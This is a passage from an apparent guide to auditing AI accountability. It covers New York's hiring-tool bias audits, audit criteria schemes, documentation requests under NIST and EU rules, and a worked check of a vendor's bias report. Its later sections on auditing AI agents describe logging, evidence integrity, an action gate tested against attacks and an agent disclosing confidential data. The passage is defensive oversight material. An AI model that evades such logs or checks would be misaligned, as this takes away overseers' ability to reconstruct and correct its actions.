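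A very large employer could have the opposite result. If it selects 40% of 50,000 men and 39% of 50,000 women, the ratio is 0.975 but z is about 3.2. The difference is almost certainly real, but much smaller. An auditor needs both figures, because the ratio measures the size of the difference and z measures the strength of the evidence for it.

The city's rule on these calculations, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, requires rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not require a z-test. The employer must publish the rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, and the number of people left out because their group was unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why.

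The rule sets no pass mark, so the employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish it and keep using the tool, although it may still be liable under other discrimination laws. One of the City of New York's worked examples has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the rule attaches no consequence to it. Lam and colleagues' criteria don't set a pass mark either, but they require the auditee to justify the group's disadvantage if a ratio is below 0.8. A regulator or court can then question that justification, whereas the city requires only the ratio.

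The ratio has two other weaknesses that an auditor can check for. The first is missing data. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 50 people whose sex the employer did not know. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 45 of 200, or 22.5%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 95 of 200, or 47.5%. The men's rate would stay at 40%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing data make the published 0.75 less certain.

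The second weakness is that, for tools that give scores, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio at the cut-off that the employer actually used.

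### What the law achieved

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. As a result, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

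Evidence about human oversight can help settle whether a tool is covered. An employer may say that its tool is not covered because recruiters weigh many factors. That is hard to believe if the review log shows that they accepted every one of the tool's recommendations, often within seconds. An auditor with access to the employer's records could check the log, which students searching a website could not see.

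Employers also had reasons not to publish their ratios. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and point out that a discrimination case could cost much more. Publishing a poor ratio might invite such a case. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, found that industry lobbying had helped to shape the law's definition of a covered tool.

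Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8, but the two results are compatible because each audit can report many ratios. The city's first worked example has 23 ratios, three of them fixed at 1.00 by definition. If each of the other 20 had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, more than half of such audits would include at least one low ratio.

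The quality of the audits was a larger problem. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range of each ratio, as in the example of the 50 unknown applicants above, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case for each group. The figure fell to 28% if the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Some audits used made-up data, including one with applicants' scores from a random number generator. Auditors can't use such data to learn how a tool treats real people.

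Employers may also rely on an audit of pooled data from several users of the same tool. That can be sensible for a small employer, but readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Such a report is weak evidence in an accountability audit of that employer.

The city's enforcement was poor too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It found one problem in the bias audits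 that 32 companies had posted, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Counts of one and 17 from the same documents show a lack of reliability, the third of the IAASB's characteristics of a suitable criterion. The wording was probably not the only cause. The department had an enforcement workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office.

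The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. In November 2026, WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). That advice concerned the department's work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about Local Law 144.

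Nobody has shown whether the law reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues thought researchers couldn't tell because employers disclosed so little. The law did create a market for auditors and made public some figures that would otherwise have stayed private. But it gives rejected applicants little help. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

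### Other ways to write criteria

Lam and colleagues derived their criteria from one law. ForHumanity, a nonprofit, drafts audit criteria with more than 1,500 contributors. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) describes criteria for several laws, including the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act. Each criterion has only two possible results, compliant and non-compliant. ForHumanity wants governments to approve the criteria and trained auditors at separate certification bodies to apply them.

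ForHumanity's criteria often refer to "Relevant Legal Frameworks" instead of naming a statute, so that they remain usable in different countries and when the law changes. The drawback is that the organisation seeking certification must first work out which laws are relevant. The meaning of a certificate also depends on local law. For example, ForHumanity supports gender equality but will leave it out of the criteria for a jurisdiction that doesn't recognise the principle. A reader comparing two certificates should therefore check where each was issued.

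ForHumanity's scheme for UK data protection law also requires an organisation that uses a supplier's AI component to show that the component has its own certificate. An employer using the hiring tool could not pass the audit by saying that only the vendor knew how the software worked.

A German scheme avoids the choice between pass and fail. The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Foundation, published it in 2020, and VDE developed it into a specification in 2022. It moves from a value to criteria, then to indicators, which are questions, and finally to observables, which are ranked answers that an assessor can check. For the hiring tool, the value might be accountability and the criterion clear responsibility. The indicator could be "Can a named person stop the tool?", with three observables:

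- Yes, and that person has stopped it or rehearsed doing so.
- Yes, but only according to a written policy.
- No.

Grading shows differences that a pass or fail would hide, and lets a hospital require the top grade where a shop might accept the second. But somebody must still decide which grade is good enough, and a company may advertise its grade without mentioning that its regulator expected a higher one.

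ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which it runs its AI. An annex lists 38 controls, such as defining responsibilities, giving staff a way to report concerns and keeping event logs. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems, including the competence of their auditors.

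A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that the employer manages AI in an orderly way. It doesn't establish that a recruiter reviewed a particular rejection, or that the hiring tool treats men and women alike. An auditor can use the standard's controls to find the right policies and people, but still needs criteria for the tool.

| Route | What it judges | Form of the result | Main gap for the hiring tool |
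|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | One tool, with the governance around it | Met or not met, for each criterion | Many judgements about whether a justification is good enough |
| ForHumanity | An AI system, under the laws of one jurisdiction | Compliant or non-compliant | Someone must first identify the relevant laws |
| German scheme | One system, value by value | A grade | Someone must set the acceptable grade |
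| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | Certified or not | Little about the treatment of individual applicants |

### The argument over standard criteria

Critics often say that standard criteria turn an audit into box-ticking. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive legal requirements can reduce an auditor's work to a checklist that misses the law's purpose. They also warn that companies could work backwards from published criteria to game the audit. For example, under the oversight criterion at the start of this section, recruiters who know that the auditor will look for a recorded decision before each rejection can open every application, click "reject" and move on.

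Standard criteria can also be a poor fit for how a tool is used. Counting a tool's selections makes sense if the tool decides who gets an interview, but makes less sense if recruiters mostly find candidates through personal contacts. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024), in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, reviewed methods of impact assessment for privacy, health, the environment and human rights, as well as for AI. They concluded that no single AI impact assessment could suit every use.

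They nevertheless favour some standardisation because, without adequate norms, developers may put their own interests first. They would standardise the process more than the answer, with criteria for the assessment's legal or ethical basis, procedure, methods, involvement of affected people, and oversight. For example, an assessor would have to identify and consult the people affected, but the template would not specify in advance which harms mattered most. They wrote about impact assessments, but the same approach could work for audits.

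Another reason for common criteria is that if every auditor writes their own, a company can choose the auditor with the easiest list, a practice known in finance as "opinion shopping". Lam and colleagues say that little prevents this in AI auditing. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", sometimes when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it had declared a failure. This doesn't prove that its clients chose it for leniency, but a shared list would make leniency easier to detect.

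New York's experience partly supports both sides. The law fixed a formula that doesn't take account of an employer's reasons, as critics of checklists would expect. Yet even the formula left room for interpretation. The most selected group should have a ratio of exactly 1, and no group should have a higher one. But 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. The worst problem, null compliance, arose because employers were left to decide whether the law covered them. Standardising scope and data further would probably have helped more than giving auditors more freedom.

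It therefore seems best to standardise who must act, which records the auditor examines and how the auditor selects them, but to allow reasoned exceptions to the condition itself. For example, an employer that fills urgent hospital shifts might be unable to have a recruiter review every rejection beforehand. It could instead propose to review each rejection within 24 hours and offer any wrongly rejected nurse the next available shift. The auditor would record the exception, the employer's reasons and which manager approved it, so that a regulator could still disagree.

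## Requesting and checking the documentation

A regulator can disagree with an exception like the hospital's only if somebody wrote the reasons down. Much of the evidence in an accountability audit consists of documents in which people recorded what they built, what they decided and who agreed. The auditor has to ask for the right documents and check whether they are accurate.

Many of the requested documents will be missing or lack detail. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, because the industry moves fast and staff work on several projects at once. The rules on what to document are also less clear, and less strictly enforced, than in fields such as healthcare. A gap may therefore come from haste rather than concealment, but someone must still be accountable for it.

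### Ten documents to request

The list below covers what the system is, then who decided what, and then what went wrong. The weak versions use the hiring tool as an example.

| Document | What it must contain | Question it answers | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description and intended use | Purpose, users, people affected, version, settings, connected software, forbidden uses | What did the organisation mean to do with the system? | A brochure promising "better hiring" |
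| Dataset documentation | Sources, dates, selection and labelling methods, missing groups, known faults | Who chose this data, and what did they know about its faults? | "Trained on industry-leading data" |
| Model documentation | Version, developer, what the model optimises for, results by group, known limits | Which model produced the score, and what did its developer warn about? | A description of last year's model |
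| Design-decision records | Options, choice, reasons, date, name of the person who decided | Who decided, and why? | A finished specification with no rejected options |
| Risk and impact assessments | Possible harms, their likelihood and severity, safeguards, who accepted the remaining risk | Who knew about the risk and went ahead? | Every risk rated "low", without evidence |
| Test reports | Version tested, data, measure, results, failures, date, signature | What did the organisation know before launch? | One average score |
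| Acceptance criteria | Thresholds, reasons for them, who set them and when | Who judged the system good enough? | Thresholds dated after the test |
| Maintenance plans | Who monitors what, how often, and what triggers a fix or withdrawal | Who has to notice when the system goes wrong? | "We monitor performance continuously" |
| Governance charters | Named duties, powers, deputies, reporting lines | Who could have stopped it? | A committee that "champions responsible AI" |
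| Incident and complaint records | What happened, who handled it, how long it took, the remedy, any change to the system | Did anyone answer for the harm? | An empty log |

The vendor probably holds the hiring tool's dataset and model documentation, but only the employer can supply its own acceptance criteria, charter and complaints. An auditor of the employer should therefore record who ought to hold each missing document.

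Auditors should ask for registers before individual documents. A register is a complete list, for example of software releases, test runs, committee meetings or complaints. An auditor who picks six test runs from the register will learn more than one who receives six chosen by the vendor. Auditors should also ask about any gaps in the numbering.

The dates on documents matter most for acceptance criteria. If the employer set a minimum impact ratio of 0.85 in January and the tool scored 0.81 in February, someone had to decide whether to launch it anyway, and the auditor can ask who made that decision. If the employer instead set the minimum at 0.80 the day after the test, the threshold only describes a result the employer already had.

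An empty complaints log also needs checking. If an employer rejected 10,000 people in a year and logged no complaints, it is more likely that applicants didn't know where to write, or that their messages went to a general recruitment inbox, than that the tool is excellent. The auditor can search that inbox and ask the vendor's support desk what the employer reported.

### Datasheets, model cards and the NIST templates

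Current templates for dataset and model documentation are largely based on two research proposals. In 2018, *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that each dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet describes the dataset's purpose, contents, collection and processing methods, suitable uses and maintainers. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. Both were voluntary, and developers could decide how much to write.

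*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out draft templates from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the draft in July 2026, accepted comments until 16 September, and plans to submit a later version to the US committee that works on international AI standards. Using the templates is voluntary.

The base templates have seven fields for a dataset and eight for a model. Organisations can extend them with a "profile", which adds detail and can make optional fields compulsory. NIST supplies a default profile for each template.

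| Field | Dataset: base template | Dataset: default profile | Model: base template | Model: default profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Required in some cases |
| Composition and origin | Recommended | Required | No such field | No such field |
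| Design | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Under the base template, a developer could truthfully claim conformity for a document that did little more than identify the model. Even the default profile for models recommends evaluation results but does not require them. Anyone who claims conformity must state whether they mean the base template or a particular profile, so an auditor should ask which, then check which fields the developer left empty.

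The details most useful for accountability are mostly optional. They include the reasons for each change to a model and how the organisation reviewed its own decisions. For datasets, however, the default profile recommends recording how the organisation checked the document's accuracy, which may include who checked it and when. Both profiles require a version number for the document, because a developer may correct the document while the dataset or model stays the same. An auditor can use that number to tell which text a manager had read before approving a launch.

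The templates don't cover whole systems, because NIST judged that practices for documenting systems were less mature. NIST defines a model narrowly, as the architecture and the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For the hiring tool, this definition leaves out the cut-off score, the screen where recruiters see the results and any filter applied after scoring. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems when NIST circulated an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Until such guidance exists, an auditor has to write the part of the request that covers the system.

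NIST's templates are meant for public documents. Amironesei and Dunietz expect internal documentation to be more thorough, so an auditor with access to the company should ask for the internal version and compare it with the public one. If the internal version lists a serious limitation that the public one omits, the auditor can ask who left it out.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act classes some systems, including hiring tools, as "high-risk". *Article 11* requires the provider (the Act's term for the developer) to draw up technical documentation before such a system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the European Commission still has to produce.

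The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, and covers much of what NIST leaves out. It applies to the system as a whole, including how the system interacts with other software and what the user sees. Several items bear directly on accountability:

- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- decisions about trade-offs between the Act's requirements
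- an assessment of the human oversight that the system needs
- test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons"
- relevant changes over the system's life, and a plan for monitoring it after sale.

Annex IV requires signatures on test reports but doesn't expressly require the names of the people who made the design choices. It also concerns the provider, so an auditor won't learn from it why the employer chose its cut-off score or how the employer handled complaints.

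General-purpose models have separate rules. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, which developers can use to meet their duties under the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it.

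The form marks each item for one or more of three recipients: the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, and "downstream providers" (companies that build the model into their own systems). Downstream providers receive the intended uses, the general types of training data and a description of how the developer cleaned it. The developer gives its reasons for its main training choices and its methods for detecting bias in the data only to the regulators, and only on request.

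If the vendor built the hiring tool on another company's model, it can ask the model's developer for additional information it needs to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act. A developer that has signed the code must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The employer has no such right under the code unless it builds a system itself, so its auditor would have to go through the vendor. Even a regulator may not learn much about motives from the form, because the recommended length for explaining how and why the developer made its key training choices is 200 words. The most useful provision for a later investigation may be that signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market.

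In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The delay for hiring tools is 16 months. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

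| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties begin for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce them for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | The AI Office can enforce them for models that were already on the market in August 2025 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Annex IV duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
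| 2 August 2028 | Annex IV duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already used |

The Act covers a hiring tool that went on the market before 2 December 2027 only if the tool's design changes significantly after that date, unless public authorities are meant to use it. An auditor examining the tool's use in 2026 therefore can't report missing Annex IV documentation as a breach of the Act. The auditor and the employer can still agree to use the annex as a voluntary criterion if the report makes this clear.

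### How much developers disclose

Two indices measure how much AI developers make public. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each recording whether the company disclosed a particular fact. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release.

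The researchers had also changed the indicators and the set of companies, so the fall doesn't mean that the same companies withdrew a third of what they used to publish. The spread of scores is more informative than the fall. IBM's score makes it hard for competitors to argue that disclosing this much is impossible, although IBM sells a different mix of products and may have less to lose by it.

The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Only four had a safety document written specifically for the agent. A buyer who reads a report on the underlying model may therefore learn nothing about what the agent can do with its tools.

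Both indices measure what companies publish, so a company with a low score may have excellent private records. For an auditor with access, a low score is mainly a reason to request more documents. A high score doesn't show that the published information is accurate.

### Testing a document

A claim in a document needs the same precise wording as any other criterion. Zhao adds two steps for claims about AI agents that work equally well for documents. First, the auditor names in advance who writes each record, because three documents by the same author may contain the same mistake, while a test report, an invoice and a customer's email come from people with different reasons for writing. Second, the auditor allows three results, "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and names the missing record when a claim is undecidable.

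Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool supplies a bias test report dated 14 January 2026. The head of data science signed it, and it gives an impact ratio of 0.91 for women, based on 640 applicants. The employer relied on the report when it approved the tool in February.

The auditor first checks the report's date and author. The file's properties give a creation date of 9 June, which looks suspicious but may only mean that somebody converted the report to a new format. The history in the vendor's document system, or the email that first carried the report to the employer, is better evidence. In this case, the email is from January and has the same report attached. The contents can also reveal a false date, for example if a report dated January mentions a feature that the vendor released in April.

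The auditor next checks the model version. The report covers version 3.2, but the employer has used version 3.4 since March. The release notes describe the update as "minor improvements", which doesn't establish whether scores changed. The auditor can ask the vendor to run the same stored applications through both versions. If the documentation includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model file, the auditor can compare it with the hash of the installed file to check whether the two are identical.

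The auditor then compares the report with other records. An export from the applicant database lists 700 people for the test period, 60 more than the report, a discrepancy the auditor could not have found from either document alone.

Before mentioning the 60 missing applicants, the auditor interviews the analyst who ran the test and asks how they prepared the data. An open question is better than "Did you exclude anyone?" because it doesn't suggest an answer. The analyst explains that a filter removed applications with incomplete employment dates. The head of data science, interviewed separately, did not know about the filter. Memory is unreliable and companies can coach their staff, so the auditor uses the interviews mainly to find out which records to look at.

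Finally, the auditor watches the analyst repeat the calculation from the stored data. With the filter on, the tool selects 160 of 390 men (41.0%) and 93 of 250 women (37.2%), which gives the reported ratio of 0.91. With the filter off, it selects 160 of 400 men (40%) and 93 of 300 women (31%), and the ratio falls to 0.78. The tool had rejected all 60 applicants whom the filter excluded, and 50 of them were women.

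The report's arithmetic was correct and its date and signature were genuine, but its claim that the tool had a ratio of 0.91 among all applicants is contradicted. The ratio was 0.78, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold. The most important finding for accountability is that nobody recorded a reason for the filter and the person who signed the report didn't know the filter existed. If the vendor had deleted the test data, the auditor could not have determined the ratio and would have recorded the deletion as a separate finding.

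Few auditors have time to do this for every document. It makes sense to choose the ones the conclusion depends on, plus a few at random so that the auditee can't predict the selection.

### Documents written for the audit

Auditees often write some of the requested documents only after they receive the request list. This need not be dishonest. A small company may have made a careful decision in a meeting without recording it, and the person who made it may now be trying to explain it accurately. But people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember better reasons for it than they had, and a language model can produce thirty polished pages of "design rationale" in minutes. Length and polish are therefore very weak evidence that anyone thought about the decision at the time.

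When a document was written after the decision it describes, the fairest approach is to treat it as a present-day account and look for evidence from the time of the decision. Calendar entries, chat messages, code comments and drafts are often more convincing than a finished report because nobody wrote them for an auditor. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations document their work throughout development and consider keeping partial, unfinished records from particular milestones. A series of these records is much harder to invent afterwards than one final document.

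A late document, such as the late approval of the cut-off score, cannot meet a criterion that required a record before the decision. Marking companies down for late documents may discourage them from writing any. An auditor can reduce this risk by reporting both that no record existed at the time and that the company has since given a plausible explanation, supported by two emails. A regulator may well treat that company more leniently than one that backdated the form.

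### When the auditee refuses

Companies commonly refuse to share documents because they are confidential, often with good reason. Training data may contain medical details, a test report may explain how to defeat a safeguard, and design records would interest competitors. An auditor who dismisses these concerns will probably get less access.

The auditor can usually narrow the request. To find out who approved the cut-off score, for example, the auditor needs the names, dates and reasons but not the formula. Code numbers can replace applicants' names, and the auditor can read a sensitive design record on the vendor's premises without taking a copy. If the company claims that a risk assessment is protected legal advice, the auditor can ask for the test results the lawyers relied on and a list of who received the advice.

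Contracts can prevent many of these disputes. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Before signing, an employer buying a hiring tool can ask for similar terms, including access for its auditor.

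Regulators have broader powers than private auditors. They also have a legal duty to protect the trade secrets they receive, so confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding documents from them. The text published by the Future of Life Institute lets the AI Office enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve documents. The office may also appoint independent auditors to help. These powers cover AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A national authority would normally oversee a hiring tool from a vendor that did not develop the underlying model.

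If the company still refuses, the auditor should report what they requested, who refused it, on what ground, and which criteria they could not decide as a result. It would be unfair to treat the refusal as proof of wrongdoing, since a company with good records may have good reasons to protect them, but it would be worse to treat the criterion as met, because any company could then pass by refusing. If the forum itself is legally entitled to the document, a company that withholds it from the forum has failed to give an account, whatever the document contains. This would apply, for example, to a company that refuses to give a regulator the record of who approved its hiring tool when the law requires it to.

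## Checking logs and other technical records

Documents contain what people chose to write down. Software also produces records while people build, test and use a system, and an auditor can check the documents against them. This kind of check exposed the error in the vendor's signed bias report. Technical records also have gaps, though, and the auditee usually controls the software that writes them.

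### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can establish about the hiring tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Who changed the cut-off score, when, and what it was before | Whether that person had the authority to change it |
| Model and configuration identifiers | Whether the version that scored an applicant is the one the vendor tested | Whether that version is any good |
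| Evaluation transcripts | The exact inputs and outputs of a test, including failures that an average hides | How the tool treats applicants unlike those in the test |
| Reproducible test runs | Whether the reported result follows from the stored data and code | Whether the test measured the right thing |
| Approval records | That someone using the manager's account approved version 3.2 in February | Whether the manager read the test report first |
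| Operational logs | Which applications the tool scored, and what the recruiter did next | Anything that the software did not log |

Logs, test reports and approval records are much more useful when they share identifiers. Suppose an applicant complains about a 6 April rejection. If the log entry includes the model's version number, the auditor can find the test report and approval for that version. Without the number, the auditor has to infer the version from the date, which doesn't work if the vendor released an update that day or ran two versions side by side.

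Reproducing a test is good evidence that the developer reported it honestly, but the result may still mean little. Zhao, who helped create a benchmark for methods of spotting AI agents with more permissions than their task needs, gives an example from it. A rerun reproduced the published output exactly. One set of rules scored 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. But flagging every agent scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six data sources. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.654, so an auditor should ask what a trivial method would have scored on the same data.

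### What a system could do and what it did

A configuration is the set of options that controls a system, such as which tools an agent may use and which actions need approval. Auditors can use it to check what the system could do, but they need a record of a run to establish what it did.

Suppose an employer's agent schedules interviews, and its configuration lets it email any address. The run records for March show that it emailed only applicants. The employer meets a criterion that the agent "emailed only applicants in March", but fails one that the agent "can use only the tools and data its task requires". An auditor who looked only at the run records would miss a permission that could cause harm later.

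The opposite mistake, treating a configuration as proof of what happened, is probably more common. Even if the configuration requires a recruiter to approve each email, somebody may have switched the approval step off for a week, or the agent may have had another way to send email. The auditor needs the run records and the history of the configuration, because a screenshot taken on the day of the audit shows only that day's settings.

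### Five dimensions of auditability for agents

An agent's actions are harder to reconstruct than those of a tool that produces one score per applicant, because a single task may involve dozens of steps. In *Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed confidential information. Nian and colleagues identify five properties, or "dimensions", that an auditor needs in order to reach a defensible verdict about what happened.

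| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the records might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a database query but not its terms or the data it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows the email but omits that a safeguard blocked an earlier draft |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent followed the rules? | A rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
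| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

A record can score well on some measures and still be useless for the question at hand. Suppose an agent sends 50 emails and its log lists 45 of them, or 90%. Each entry should give the recipient, attachment, time and approver, but the software never records the approver, so each entry has 75% of the required fields. Nobody can tell from this log whether a person approved any of the 50 emails. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries it has.

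One proposal defines four levels of evidence integrity. At level 0, people can change entries without detection. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a mathematical link between entries that exposes later edits, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

The best time to check an agent's record-keeping is before anyone uses the agent, because after an incident an auditor cannot add information that nobody recorded. Keeping detailed records need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues describe a gate that checks each action before the agent takes it and signs a record of the decision. The gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model usually takes to respond. It stopped all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It was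 weakest on responsibility, because it recorded which agent acted but not the full chain of people and agents behind the request.

One tested method recovers some information without logs. Each agent leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text it writes. An auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part, but cannot tell from the pattern whether an agent followed a policy. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only about 22% to 24% in a harsher test that stripped out all agent identifiers.

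The evidence has clear limits, most of which Nian and colleagues acknowledge. It all comes from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet done a complete audit using all five dimensions. Their evidence that current agents are hard to audit is also indirect. A scan of six open-source projects found 617 security problems, which they treat as a sign of weak record-keeping, but a project with insecure code can still have good logs.

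Their idea of accountability is also narrower than Bovens's. They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it followed its policies and who was responsible for any violation. An employer's agent could satisfy all five dimensions even if rejected applicants had nowhere to complain and no regulator could impose a penalty. The dimensions are therefore a good checklist for an agent's records, but the auditor has to examine the forum and the consequences separately.

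### Linking technical events to decisions

Organisations often keep technical records and approvals in different places, so an auditor may learn what changed and who approved something but be unable to connect the two. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows the chatbot's advice, and the bank's underwriters later judge the recommended mortgage unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model, instructions and options were in use on the day of the chat, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. At many organisations, this information is scattered across software logs, configuration files and email threads.

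Ojewale and colleagues propose putting technical events and human decisions in one audit trail, in the order they happened. Software adds the technical events automatically, such as the end of a training run, a test result or a new configuration. People add three kinds of decision:

- an approval, for example of a model for use
- a waiver, which allows an exception to the usual controls for a stated time or purpose
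- an attestation, which is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete.

Each decision names its owner and gives the reason and the scope. All entries use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an auditor can pull out everything that concerns one version. For the hiring tool, the result might look like this:

| Date | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Approval | The head of recruitment approves version 3.2 for all jobs |
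| 2 March | Waiver | The IT manager allows version 3.4 without a new bias test, for warehouse jobs only, until 1 April |
| 2 March | Technical event | Version 3.4 replaces version 3.2 for all jobs |
| 6 April | Technical event | Version 3.4 scores a nurse's application below the cut-off |

These four entries show that the waiver never covered nurses and had expired before the nurse applied. They also give the auditor a reason to ask whether the IT manager had the authority to waive a bias test. If the records had been kept separately, the auditor might have found only a routine software update. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of the trail, for high-risk systems, could require approval before any deployment.

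The design also allows for vendors that won't share their logs. A vendor can publish a signed reference to an entry in its log, along with a few non-sensitive details such as the model's version number. The employer's auditor can then verify that the entry exists and is unchanged, without seeing the vendor's training data.

An audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. Version 3.4 came before the nurse's rejection, but the auditor would have to run the same application through version 3.2 to find out whether the update caused the rejection. People also write the reasons for their own decisions, so an approval in the trail can be as uninformative as one on paper. Ojewale and colleagues released a small open-source program to show that the design is practical, and left later research to test whether audit trails change how organisations behave. Nian and colleagues add that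 the trail covers the life of a model but not the individual steps an agent takes, so an auditor of an agent would also need detailed run records.

### Making a claim auditable

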